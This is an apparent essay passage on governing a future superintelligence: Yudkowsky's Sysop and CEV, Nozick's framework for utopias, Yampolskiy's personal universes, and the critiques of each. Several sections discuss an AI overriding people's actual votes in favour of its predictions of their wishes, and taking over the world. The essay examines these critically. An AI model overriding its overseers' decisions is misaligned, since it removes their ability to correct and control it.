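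But to find hidden cruelty, the Sysop would have to inspect what runs on everyone's computers. Peterson and colleagues discuss an approach that might make this tolerable, in which automatic monitors reveal nothing to any human unless they detect something people have agreed in advance to treat as an alarm. They cite Thinthread, a surveillance system that William Binney started at the U.S. National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals, which officials could read only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and later adopted a similar system without those protections. Surveillance with built-in privacy is therefore possible, but the system's owner can remove the privacy protections, and a Sysop's subjects would have to trust it never to do so.

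Yudkowsky did not think programmers should decide whether to have a Sysop. They would give the AI basic moral aims, and the AI would work out whether a Sysop served them. If someone showed that neither of his two problems existed, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, he would no longer have a reason to expect one. He listed what he called factual statements that would favour independent civilisations instead, such as that no single entity can be trusted with power, or that the frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh that of people trapped in hellish polises. Whether power corrupts AIs is a factual question, but weighing a Sysop-hater's annoyance against a torture victim's suffering requires a moral judgement. He therefore left the AI to make a moral decision as well as a prediction, and gave the public no part in either.

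### A six-billionth share each

Yudkowsky worried that if the Sysop redivided the solar system for every new copy of a person, humanity might reproduce itself into poverty within seconds. He suggested dividing the available mass once, among the six billion or so people alive at the time, and tracking ownership afterwards. Anyone who wanted to create a new citizen would have to hand over at least one Minimum Living Space. This might be enough computing power for the newcomer to think at full speed and keep forming memories until the end of the universe, or only until mining probes came back from Alpha Centauri. The rule would be unnecessary if computing power grew faster than anyone could copy themselves.

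Suppose the minimum is a millionth of a share. Ann starts with a full share, or a million minimums. She makes a copy and gives it half, then both of them do the same, and so on. After n rounds her line has 2ⁿ members, who each hold 1,000,000/2ⁿ minimums. After 19 rounds there are 524,288 members with about 1.9 minimums each. A twentieth round would require 1,048,576 minimums, but the line has only a million. At one round a day, Ann's line reaches its limit in 19 days, without taking anything from her neighbours.

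The copies end up poorer instead, since someone who started with a full share and never copied herself would be about half a million times richer than each member of Ann's line. The size of the minimum also matters little, since cutting it to a billionth of a share allows only ten more doublings. Yudkowsky's rule applies only when someone creates a new citizen. If the citizen can later gamble her minimum away, there may be people who can't afford to think, but preventing her from doing so would limit what people may do with their own property.

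Peterson and colleagues revive Inheritance Day, a proposal from Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Everyone alive on a chosen day would get an equal, permanent and tradeable share of all unclaimed resources in space. Peterson and colleagues are mainly concerned with bargaining power. They argue that civilisation tends to serve people because people can offer skills or capital in exchange. If machines make human skills worthless, people who own nothing will have nothing to offer, while anyone with capital will get high returns from a fast-growing economy.

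They prefer unclaimed resources because nobody has to give anything up, and they expect a single distribution to meet less opposition than repeated redistribution. They also prefer a single distribution to homesteading, in which people gain land by occupying it and waste effort racing to get there first. Because most people have never managed much capital, a trust would hold most of each share and release it gradually. Such trusts are sensible for young heirs, but these trustees would control most of humanity's new wealth until it was released, and somebody would have to appoint them.

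They concede that nobody has yet defined an equal share. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses, but dividing everything in space among billions of people with different tastes is much more complex. Yudkowsky, for example, thought it would be fair to leave Earth to those who stayed if their share of humanity was at least as large as Earth's share of the solar system's mass. Earth is about three millionths of that mass, so 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough. But people don't value Earth by its mass, and many who left might feel they had given up much more than their share of it.

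Trade would correct some mistakes. Peterson and colleagues appeal to a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase, which says that people with clear property rights and no bargaining costs will trade until no further change could benefit everyone, whoever owned what at the start. Because the theorem would apply even if one person had started with everything, it can't show that the starting point was fair. They also borrow a thought experiment from the investor Jaan Tallinn, in which humanity secures only one galaxy out of a hundred billion and still has about fifty star systems for every person alive. Even an unequal division of that much might make everyone rich, but it would not stop the largest owners from having far more power than anyone else.

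### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick reached a similar arrangement without a superintelligence in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asks the reader to imagine a world to live in and its inhabitants, each of whom may stay or leave for another world they imagine, where everyone has the same right. Nozick calls a world an "association" if anyone may leave it, and an "east-berlin" if it keeps people in. A tyrant's world empties at once, because his subjects would rather live in a similar world without him. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world they would rather join. Worlds therefore compete for members as firms compete for workers, and Nozick argues informally that each person will receive roughly what their presence is worth to the others.

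In real life the worlds become communities, which people may join, leave or start. Nozick concluded that "Utopia is a framework for utopias", in which people can pursue their own ideals together but can't impose them on anyone else. He thought this was right even if one kind of society would be best for everyone, because nobody could work out in advance what it was. To illustrate this, he asked readers to picture cavemen designing the best possible society for all time. He argued that it is better to try many communities and let people abandon the bad ones.

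Nozick insisted that people have to try communities out for real, though a superintelligence might seem able to simulate these experiments instead. A simulation detailed enough to show how people would fare in a bad society might contain minds that suffer in it, in which case the Sysop would be causing the cruelty it was meant to prevent.

Nozick also saw that the freedom to leave doesn't protect people if someone else has designed their wishes. If you imagined a world of slaves who wanted nothing more than to serve you, none of them would leave. He therefore ruled out designing inhabitants in ways you know will make them prefer your world. This works in a thought experiment, but a person designing digital minds with a superintelligence's help would know the effects of nearly every choice. Either the rule would forbid making any mind that was sure to love its home, or someone would have to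 decide which kinds of built-in contentment were acceptable. The philosopher Ralf Bader suggests in *The framework for utopia* that random populations would simplify Nozick's model. Parents have children in roughly this way, but few people would want an AI to create minds that way.

Bader also explains why real communities don't behave like Nozick's imagined worlds. People may stay in a bad community because leaving is too hard, so their staying doesn't prove that they like it. Uploading might make travel nearly effortless, but it wouldn't make a person's friends want to come along. Real communities can also affect each other, unlike imagined worlds.

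According to Bader, Nozick's framework can satisfy everybody's preferences about their own community, but not their preferences about other people's communities or about the framework itself. Someone who wants the whole world to follow her religion can live among fellow believers, but she can't force anyone else to join them. Bader defends this limit because preferences about one's own community are the largest set, chosen without arbitrary exclusions, that could in principle all be satisfied together. On this approach, Ann's preferences about whether Ben uploads would not count, nor would his about whether she does. But Bader accepts that Nozick's framework is not neutral in every sense, because any framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one.

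The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reports that in 2001 Nozick divided ethics into layers and held that a society may enforce only the "ethics of respect". This layer consists of negative rights, which require others to leave a person alone but don't require them to help her. Yudkowsky's scheme enforces more, since somebody must give every new citizen a Minimum Living Space. I think he was right to add this, because without it a person could create someone who had all of Nozick's negative rights but no computing power to run on.

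### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) took separation further. He divided the problem of aligning an AI with humanity into learning what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on the result. He thought it was probably impossible to combine everyone's values without sacrificing somebody's interests, so he proposed skipping that step. Each person would get a simulated universe that continually adjusted to her wishes. It could be dangerous or unfair if she liked, and it could have an "undo button" for experiences she regretted. She could enter it as an upload or keep her biological body, which robots would look after.

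The other inhabitants of a personal universe would be philosophical zombies, beings that behave exactly like conscious people but experience nothing. Yampolskiy would let a user play a king or a villain, which seems harmless if there are no victims, but nobody now knows how to tell whether a convincing imitation of a person feels anything. If some of the characters do, a sadist's personal universe is one of Yudkowsky's hellish polises. The Sysop would have to set a standard for consciousness and check every universe against it. A standard that missed some conscious characters would permit torture, while one that excluded any character who might be conscious would ban the realistic company that makes the universes worth living in.

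Yampolskiy claims that this arrangement is better for everyone except people who want others to get less of what they value. But suppose a mother wants to spend her life near her son, and he would rather have a universe of his own. She wishes him no harm, but in her own universe she could have only an imitation of him. Yampolskiy allows visits, and two or more people could share a universe by agreeing on values that suit them all. He accepts that a shared universe would suit each of them less well, and would give them a "divorce" option. Anyone who wants to live with real people must therefore still face the problem of combining values, which the proposal was supposed to avoid, though on a smaller scale.

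He also suggests that users should probably forget they are in a simulation, so that they don't suffer from feeling that nothing is real. This conflicts with Nozick's main safeguard, because a person can't decide to leave if she doesn't know there is anywhere else to go. The Sysop could periodically restore her memory and ask whether she wants to leave, or it could guess her answer, but a guess would give her no real control.

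All these universes would still depend on a shared physical world. Yampolskiy's list of unsolved problems includes the danger that someone will sabotage that world and the role of a superintelligence as its "operating system", dividing resources among the universes. His proposal therefore depends on something like a Sysop and adds these resources to what it must allocate.

### What would still need a public decision

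People agree that coercion is wrong, but the Sysop would still have to decide what counts as coercion. A laser aimed at your house is an easy case. A harder case is Ann persuading Ben to give her his whole share, using arguments that a superintelligence tailored to his weaknesses. If this violates his rights, ordinary advertising may come close to a violation, and if it doesn't, the property scheme will not protect ordinary people for long. The Sysop would also have to decide whether parents who raise a child to fear the outside world are exercising their own freedom or taking away the child's.

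Yudkowsky thought a good enough AI would not need explicit instructions for every situation. Nozick argued that nobody could write exceptionless rules in advance, so people would have to judge particular cases. He noted that this doesn't by itself show that each person should judge for herself. Courts already combine general rules with judgement, but a Sysop would block an act before it happened, leaving no act for a court to judge. If no child could refuse a flag salute, for example, no court could consider a refusal. People should at least be able to appeal, and the judges would need the power to make the Sysop change its interpretation.

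The first distribution is another public decision, even if an AI carries it out. Someone has to choose the date, the unit of measurement and the minimum share. The minimum limits the population. With six billion shares and a minimum of a millionth of a share, the solar system could hold at most six quadrillion people. People could also exploit the date. If Drexler's Inheritance Day were announced three weeks ahead and copies counted, Ann could go through her 19 doublings first and claim 524,288 shares.

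No division of property would make every decision private, either. If Ann builds solar panels near the Sun, they may shade Ben's panels further out. The two of them might settle this themselves, but billions of people who want the same sunlight would need a rule. They would also have to decide whether to send probes to other stars, which could provoke whoever lived there, and how to prepare for a threat from outside the solar system. People who use their right to leave can also affect those who stay. If sixty of a town's hundred residents upload, the other forty may lose their school and their doctor, even though nobody has violated their rights. Giving each person a separate territory would not satisfy people who value governing a place together. Yudkowsky later doubted that pure individualism was the right answer. Some philosophers also object that even a benevolent master dominates those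 it protects.

The founding generation could at least be consulted, though Yudkowsky's AI would not wait for a vote. Their children and copies would arrive too late for that, born into a solar system that earlier people had already divided, under an enforcer nobody could remove, with perhaps one minimum each. Inheritance is unfair today too, but fortunes rarely last forever, and a society can tax them. The founders could reserve part of the mass for those who come later. If they divided only half, each would still have half a million minimums in the example above, and the other half would give three quadrillion newcomers one minimum each. But unless the rules for sharing the reserve took account of how fast people reproduced, the quickest copiers would take most of it. A public body would therefore have to ration it for as long as people went on creating new minds.

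## Should rights be fixed in advance or left to what humanity would want?

A Sysop needs a list of rights to protect, but Yudkowsky (2004) declined to write one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent. He was no longer sure of that view, and he thought a programmer who built it into a superintelligence would be making a moral choice for the whole species. He proposed that the AI instead work out what humanity would want and act on that, so any rights would depend on the result.

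### From one person's wish to humanity's

The proposal, CEV for short, starts from the difference between what a person decides and what he wants. Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. His decision is box A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is box B. An AI with a detailed model of Fred's mind could extrapolate his volition by predicting what he would choose if he knew what the AI knows.

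Better knowledge is one of four changes the AI would imagine. Another is more time to think. Someone building an elaborate contraption of ropes and sticks to reach a banana might prefer a much simpler one after another week of thought. The AI would also imagine people as more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI finds that Fred simply hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at his plan if he hated Steve less. It therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Finally, the AI would model people growing up further together, since nobody forms values alone.

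Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how much to trust a prediction of what someone would want. "Spread" is how unpredictable the person's extrapolated wish is. "Muddle" is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only until he has one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him where the diamond was, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he wouldn't understand his own extrapolated wish.

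The AI would then look for coherence, which is strong agreement among many people's volitions, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. The strength and clarity of a wish would count as well as the number of people who share it. Yudkowsky wrote that a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might be countered by a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. He gave no formula, but as an illustration, suppose a group's influence is its share of the population multiplied by the strength of its wish, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the 60 per cent have a wish of strength 0.1, their influence is 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06. If the 10 per cent have an opposing wish of strength 0.9, their influence is 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the smaller group prevails. The larger group would prevail if the strength of its wish rose above 0.15.

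Brighouse and Fleurbaey also let a minority outweigh a majority, but only if the minority has more at stake. In CEV, strong emotions and settled philosophical views add weight as well. Someone with a firm conviction about her neighbour's religion could gain influence over that religion even if it didn't affect her own life. Extrapolation might change her mind, but if it didn't, CEV wouldn't discount her conviction.

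Another part of the proposal works more like a right. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't press cheesecake on people today, but it should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

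All of this makes up the "initial dynamic", the first procedure the AI runs. Its main task is to find out what humanity would want to replace it with. That might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. If it found that people would not want to be governed by their extrapolated volitions, the system would shut down or turn into something they preferred.

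While revising the paper, Yudkowsky decided that the weighting rules mostly didn't belong in this first procedure. If every change to the rules requires a compromise, then abolishing the compromise requires one too, and humanity might never escape the programmers' first attempt. He wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. The rules about coherence became optional features of a pleasant future world that humanity could adopt later. They might still appear at the start, but only if they didn't block better rules.

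This weakens the protection when a minority needs it most. The 10 per cent in the example could block an ordinary rule they strongly opposed. But the founding decision determines whether a minority can block rules at all, and a large majority might win that decision.

### Rovner's objection

Christian Rovner, one of the readers whose questions the paper answers, was uneasy about this. Yudkowsky had imagined a case in which only 20 per cent of humanity, when extrapolated, cared about kindness. The other 80 per cent might pass a rule letting anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. They might also vote to exclude the 20 per cent from the procedure, or to make sure they grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility under his proposal.

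The illustrative weights wouldn't prevent it. If all of the 20 per cent objected with the maximum strength of 1, their influence would be 0.20, and the 80 per cent would outweigh them with any strength above 0.25. A minority of 1 per cent could resist only if the other 99 per cent hardly cared, with a strength of about 0.01 or less.

Rovner thought some things were wrong whatever the majority wanted. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could learn about an inalienable right only from the people who believed in it, because no other record of it exists. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of such a right to have power over him. Rovner said he wanted the minority to have power over themselves, not over him. Yudkowsky replied that this was already an individualist system, and that choosing it for humanity meant imposing libertarianism on everyone. He said that writing in a bill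 of rights would be "taking over the world", and that if he set down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

Where an AI would learn about rights doesn't show that majorities should decide them. The Supreme Court learned from Jehovah's Witnesses that the flag salute violated their faith, but it protected them without asking whether most West Virginians agreed. Rovner's answer was also better than Yudkowsky allowed. A right over oneself mostly obliges other people to leave its holder alone, which is a much smaller power than a vote over their lives. Yudkowsky had a stronger argument about cases where one person's freedom includes control over minds she has created.

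His worry about errors is serious, but it applies more to long lists of rights than to short ones. Suppose a programmer has a 70 per cent chance of being correct about each right, independently of the others. The chance of being correct about all of them is about 3 per cent for ten rights (0.7¹⁰) and 34 per cent for three. The programmer would also be surer of some rights than of others, and could write down only the one or two that seemed safest. But leaving out a right can also be a mistake, and it may be just as permanent if the first majority exploits the omission.

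Yudkowsky had a more interesting reason for refusing. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. He would not want them to build in their own doctrines, so he shouldn't build in his. They would want him to include the whole world in the extrapolation, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. The test is fair because the rule must be one that people would accept without knowing who will apply it.

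But the same test supports at least one fixed right. As Yudkowsky noted, only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so his imaginary Muslim programmers would fear a majority that voted to stop counting them. He would fear the same thing if they were building the machine. Both would have reason to want a guarantee that no majority could remove anyone from the extrapolation. This would protect everyone's part in the decision, as entrenched voting rights do in a democracy, without deciding anything about property or religion.

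Yudkowsky guessed that whatever replaced the initial dynamic would contain a bill of rights that ruled out the worst outcomes. It might bind every later system forever, even if people changed their minds. He didn't object to permanent rights, but he thought that the decision to create them should come from humanity's volition and that he was not wise enough to make it himself.

### Does the hatch open only one way?

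The main argument for starting with a collective procedure is that it keeps more options open. If humanity's combined volition favours giving each person complete control of her own life, the AI can arrange it. Yudkowsky argued that if the AI instead started by giving each person whatever she alone would want, people would have no way to change the rules about who counts as an individual or how individuals may affect one another. Any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. He called this a one-way hatch, and he told Rovner that he would have favoured starting with individuals if the hatch had led from individual volitions to a collective one instead.

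Yudkowsky gave the example of a six-month-old. He thought it has no wish to become an adult human, because that plan exists in its genes and its parents' minds but not yet in its own. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's mind might turn it into something very capable that never became human. Yudkowsky expected that perhaps 95 per cent of people would want to prevent this. But few defenders of individual rights would leave a baby to its own wishes. The law gives it guardians, much as Brighouse and Fleurbaey give a trustee to anyone who can't represent themselves. An individual scheme could include guardians from the start, although the programmers would have to decide what powers they had.

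The one-way argument is also based on what each system could become and leaves out what it is likely to do first. A collective procedure can turn into anything, including a regime that nobody can change, so the options are certain to stay open only until the first decision. If 80 per cent of humanity excluded the other 20 per cent, that choice would be as hard to reverse as anything a programmer could fix in advance. Yudkowsky's eternal bill of rights would also prevent later change, though for better reasons.

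An individual scheme could include an amendment clause. The programmers could give each person control over her own life but let nine tenths of all living people change the rules. Yudkowsky might fairly answer that this clause is itself a collective procedure. In that case, the programmers must decide how much agreement a change requires and whether to forbid some changes altogether, rather than choose between two kinds of system.

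A 90 per cent threshold would stop 80 per cent of people from disenfranchising the rest, but it would also stop them from banning a cruel practice that the other 20 per cent wanted to keep. Suppose that changes with 80 per cent support are good nine times out of ten, that a good change which fails can pass later, and that a bad one is permanent. Let D be the harm from delaying a good change and H the harm from a bad one. The expected harm is 0.9 × D with the threshold and 0.1 × H without it, so the threshold is better whenever H is more than nine times D. That is easy to believe for a harm that lasts as long as civilisation. Yudkowsky's own caution about irreversible steps therefore supports a demanding threshold, at least for changes that can't be undone.

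No voting threshold would help the tortured minds in his example, because they have no vote. An individual scheme wouldn't help them either if it treated whatever ran on a person's computer as her own business. They would need either a protection written in beforehand or a check from outside the procedure.

### An off switch without a steering wheel

Yudkowsky did allow an outside check on CEV. He thought programmers must never adjust it while it was running, but they could refuse to build it or shut it down at any time before the final decision to release it. They might also appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

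This limits how precisely anyone can control the outcome. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information. Yudkowsky thought programmers could have three tries, and choosing among three designs carries about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3). He was very reluctant to let them look through sixteen designs, which would be four bits. Even choosing which rights to include from a list of ten that somebody else had drafted would take ten bits, because there would be 1,024 possible bills. But the number of bits doesn't measure how much depends on the answer, since a single bit is enough to decide whether humanity gets this future at all.

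The judge's task would be very hard. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Some would be horrified at a federal law against slavery, and even most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people. He thought something about a good future was guaranteed to horrify us too. The judge would have to distinguish moral progress from disaster without having lived through the arguments behind the changes. Yudkowsky doubted he could get ten such questions right himself. The judge could also only accept or reject the whole future, even if it were excellent except for one terrible practice.

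Looking at the outcome also tempts people to change it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea by Yudkowsky, gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV, look at its result and are dismayed to find no glorious deaths in battle. Overriding it would defeat its purpose, but if they refuse to look, a hidden error might turn them all into paperclips. The page suggests letting one person look and report a single yes or no, perhaps from a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The programmers would then learn nothing they could use to steer the next attempt.

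Arbital also proposes a more elaborate check in case 90 per cent of humanity would choose a world where they themselves had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them:

1. The AI extrapolates the volition of everyone alive.
2. It separately extrapolates the volition of those who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and this second volition accepts or rejects the first result as a whole.
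3. If it rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' volition votes again, and a second rejection shuts the AI down.

People who lost influence at the third step would have a weak complaint, since the parts of them that lost it would have done the same to others. The contributors' veto is harder to defend. It works like an upper house whose seats go to the funders and engineers of a single project. If designers accept that something besides humanity's combined volition may limit the outcome, a published ban on creating people in order to torture them seems no worse than the veto. Everyone could read the ban and argue about it beforehand, but nobody could question the contributors' extrapolated selves.

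Thomas Cederborg, a persistent critic of CEV, doubts that a veto changes much. He argues in *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* (2023) that finding a good aim for a superintelligence remains urgent, because nobody can reliably tell a good aim from one whose success would be far worse than extinction. For the veto to help, a Last Judge would have to recognise a bad aim from its predicted results, and the off switch would have to work.

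### What if people would never agree?

Besides the risk that a majority agrees on something terrible, there may be no agreement at all. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, pointed out that a prediction of humanity's wishes is a range of possible futures with different probabilities. There may be no single collective volition that fits the whole range, and he found it hard to imagine a case in which one would, however powerful the AI was.

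Even one person could reach different moral views after learning more and thinking longer. Suppose Fred would become a strict egalitarian if he read about poverty and then about liberty, but a strict libertarian if he read the same books in the opposite order. Yudkowsky accepted that different versions of Fred would probably write different AIs, and he called such differences "spread". If most moral disagreements are like this, more thinking won't settle them.

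He nevertheless gave several reasons to expect some convergence. Many people disagree only because at least one side has its facts wrong, or because they haven't thought a problem through. Hatreds also tend to cancel each other out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want incompatible things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This argument doesn't establish how common each kind of wish is, and two hostile groups might also agree on something unpleasant for a third.

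CEV doesn't need agreement about everything, however. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the AI should act only on the coherent parts and keep other possibilities open. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone wants not to be killed by a machine that makes paperclips, but people want many different pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. If the AI found no agreement even about the machine, its designers would have picked a silly definition of what people want and should think again. Arbital warns that they couldn't do this many times, because after a dozen attempts the definition that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

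This answers Hibbard if the aim is only to prevent catastrophes. It does much less to settle people's rights, because the AI would find no agreement in the disputed cases. Suppose people remained evenly divided, after any amount of thought, on whether a person may create minds that suffer. An AI that stayed out of the matter would be letting the owners of the computers create them. It is fair to let each person choose a pizza topping because the choice affects nobody else, but this choice does affect others. When an AI leaves a decision alone, whoever already controls it gets to make it. Designers therefore need a default rule for disagreements, and that rule would settle many of the questions that a bill of rights would.

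The amount of agreement the AI requires also has to come from outside humanity's volition. If the AI needs almost complete agreement, a small group who think that death gives life meaning could stop it from curing old age for everyone else. If it needs only a bare majority, 51 per cent of people could take the belongings of the other 49. Humanity's volition could change the requirement later, but the AI needs an initial requirement before it can find out what that volition is.

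### Choosing whom to extrapolate

Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." In *What I Think, If Not Why*, part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (2008) described himself as strongly individualistic and said he was barred from programming even that view into an AI. Hanson replied in the comments that many people would regard any attempt to build an AI that took over the world as an act of war against them, however much it considered their wishes. Yudkowsky answered that a person who divides a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as one who seizes it all. That is true, but the person dividing this pie has already taken it without asking, and the others have to trust him to divide it fairly.

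People might also disagree about what counts as an equal share. One commenter on Arbital's page lists people with different views: one wants equal weight for every living person, another wants to include all creatures whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, and a rich woman wants weight according to present influence. The commenter thinks none of these is so natural that everyone would settle on it. If the purpose is to avoid a fight over AI, giving everyone equal weight may fail, because it takes influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs.

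The page defends "everyone now alive" as a simple boundary that includes all the people who could object, and adds that their volitions can bring others in later. This is a sensible way to prevent a quarrel but a weaker account of who deserves a say, because it gives a founding generation power over everyone who comes later. It also assumes that the people building the AI will be free to choose the boundary. Hibbard thought the proposal ignored politics before the Singularity. He expected the U.S. government to take over any small group that came close to succeeding, citing its attempt in 1977 to suppress encryption work by George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist. He also noted that if CEV failed and shut itself down, nothing would stop someone else from building a superintelligence by another method. He proposed public regulation, which addresses a different part of the problem.

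### When would people vote for themselves?

Yudkowsky saw CEV as a temporary arrangement that would give humanity time to grow up. He argued that a person's present decision already counts toward her volition, but a strong prediction of regret can outweigh it. As people became wiser and better informed, the gap between their decisions and their volitions would shrink. Eventually their direct votes could settle matters without a special clause telling the AI to hand over power. He counted it as an advantage that people would never turn their destiny over to an outside god.

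Until then, nobody would really be voting. The AI might not even model each person exactly. Yudkowsky suggested that it could be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree with some proposal, and that this might be accurate enough for designing its successor. This would amount to an opinion poll of people as they would be after learning a great deal more, and even an excellent poll would not mean that real people had agreed to the proposal.

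The AI's estimates would also determine when people began governing themselves. If 70 per cent of people voted to start tomorrow, but the AI predicted that they would bitterly regret it, the prediction could outweigh the vote. If the AI had misjudged them, the same error would lead it to disregard their protest. They would also find it hard to argue without seeing the AI's reasoning, and Yudkowsky thought that a CEV which displayed its reasoning would harm people by tempting them to consult their volitions instead of inventing their own philosophies.

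Yudkowsky wanted the opposite rule between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision should stand, and he should not believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. Yudkowsky treated people differently because he thought they were poor at extrapolating each other and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. A well-made AI might have neither fault, but citizens would want some way to find out. One safeguard would be to make the AI hand over power after a fixed date, or once a large majority had actually voted for it, even if the AI predicted that people would regret it. This would be another right set before anyone knew what humanity's volition was, and it would protect people from the AI's mistakes as well as from one another.

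### What became of the proposal

Yudkowsky called the paper obsolete before he had finished it and said he might scrap the idea in 2005. He kept the idea, but his expectations for it changed. Arbital describes CEV as the ideal use of a superintelligence if its makers are extremely confident that they can give it a very complicated goal. It says they should not try this with their first superintelligence, which should do a limited task that removes the immediate danger. People could agree in advance on CEV as the goal for the second.

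In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note conceding Cederborg's argument about one way of combining people's wishes, a bargaining scheme that starts from the possibility of making a random person dictator. A few people who truly wanted to hurt everyone else could use that possibility to demand nearly everything. Yudkowsky concluded that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt, even after long deliberation. In the discussion of Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), a reader proposed an individual right fixed in advance, which would forbid any outcome that contains someone who hasn't consented to being there. The reply granted that this would remove some bad outcomes, but doubted that it would do enough.

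Cederborg (2025) widens his earlier criticism in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, which traces the faults of several proposals to the basic idea of an AI that does what a group wants. One could try to repair this idea by giving each person special influence over other people's wishes about her, so that Ben's wish that Ann would upload counted only if Ann approved. The AI would then combine the group's wishes with individual rights, as most constitutions do, rather than simply do what the group wanted.

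Yudkowsky now thinks the question can wait. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online companion to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still offers CEV as their attempt at an answer and recommends extrapolating all living humans. But it treats the topic mostly as a distraction, because nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal, and because talking about what to do with a superintelligence makes it look like a prize worth racing for. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban first. People can agree on a ban without agreeing about rights, which is a good reason to put the ban first, but not a reason to leave the question of rights until someone is ready to build a superintelligence.

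Habryka (2026) is more optimistic about extrapolation. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* argues that even a dictator's extrapolated wishes would probably lead to a flourishing world. On this view, such leaders do much of what looks evil because they have to in order to stay in power, and they would no longer need to if they had nothing to fear. Habryka is more than 90 per cent confident that Putin's extrapolated wishes would turn out well, but allows that people's values may diverge greatly as they reflect, and still wants broad representation. Several commenters disagree. One thinks that many people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and that a religious zealot might still want sinners in hell after losing his faith, because that had become his picture of justice. This commenter would rather see humanity go extinct than see Putin control a superintelligence. Nobody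 has ever extrapolated a person's wishes in this way, so both sides rely mostly on their impressions of human nature.

If Habryka is right, the 80 per cent majority that Yudkowsky fears is unlikely, and a bill of rights would seldom be needed against it. But his argument concerns how good the future would be as a whole. He grants that a ruler who hated a man called Bob might keep him alive on the old Earth and torture him for eternity, but replies that this would not outweigh the good in the rest of the universe unless the ruler made enormous numbers of copies of Bob. That may be true of the total, but Bob would still be tortured, and only a right could protect him.

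## Who would count as a voter?

An AI that extrapolates humanity's wishes needs a list of the people to include, and so does an ordinary election. Voters can't draw up the first list themselves, because nobody yet knows who the voters are. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of Northern Ireland. A referendum on its future could include only the people who live there, everyone in the United Kingdom, or the people of the Irish Republic as well. A unionist and an Irish nationalist can both be sincere democrats, yet the unionist may think the United Kingdom is obviously the right electorate while the nationalist thinks its borders are a kind of gerrymandering.

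The political theorist Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democracy cannot settle such disputes. Even under the all-affected principle, somebody has to decide whom a decision affects. If that takes a vote, somebody has to decide who can vote on it, and so on without end. Arrhenius replies that we don't need a vote to determine whom a decision affects. That depends on what people's interests are and what the decision would do to them, and voting doesn't change either. He draws a comparison with utilitarians, who think we should maximise well-being but not that we should define it in whatever way would maximise it.

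This removes the logical puzzle, but unionists and nationalists could accept all of it and still disagree about who should vote. Arrhenius also mentions in a footnote that Whelan's regress obviously ends when everybody is included, since there is then no need for an earlier decision about whom to exclude.

### A vote for everyone on Earth

Arrhenius gives another example to support a very wide electorate. The U.S. government wants to test a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere. It can test it over the Nevada desert, where the fallout will kill a few Americans, or near the border, where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. It holds a referendum, and Americans vote overwhelmingly for the border. If existing states are the right electorates, this is a perfectly democratic decision, and a better one than choosing Nevada would have been. Creating a superintelligence would resemble the border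 test on a much larger scale, because it would affect people in every country, whichever country built it.

One objection is that a world electorate would create permanent minorities. Iceland has about 400,000 people, roughly one in 20,000 of humanity. Losing a vote is tolerable for people who expect to win others, but Icelanders could lose every vote on fishing or the language of their schools. People also value governing themselves with others who share their institutions, even when outsiders might govern them better. And a vote works badly without a debate that all the voters can follow. The world has no common language, newspapers or parties, and many people live under governments that punish dissent, so a world majority might include hundreds of millions of people who had heard only one side. Machine translation would help with the language barrier but not with censorship.

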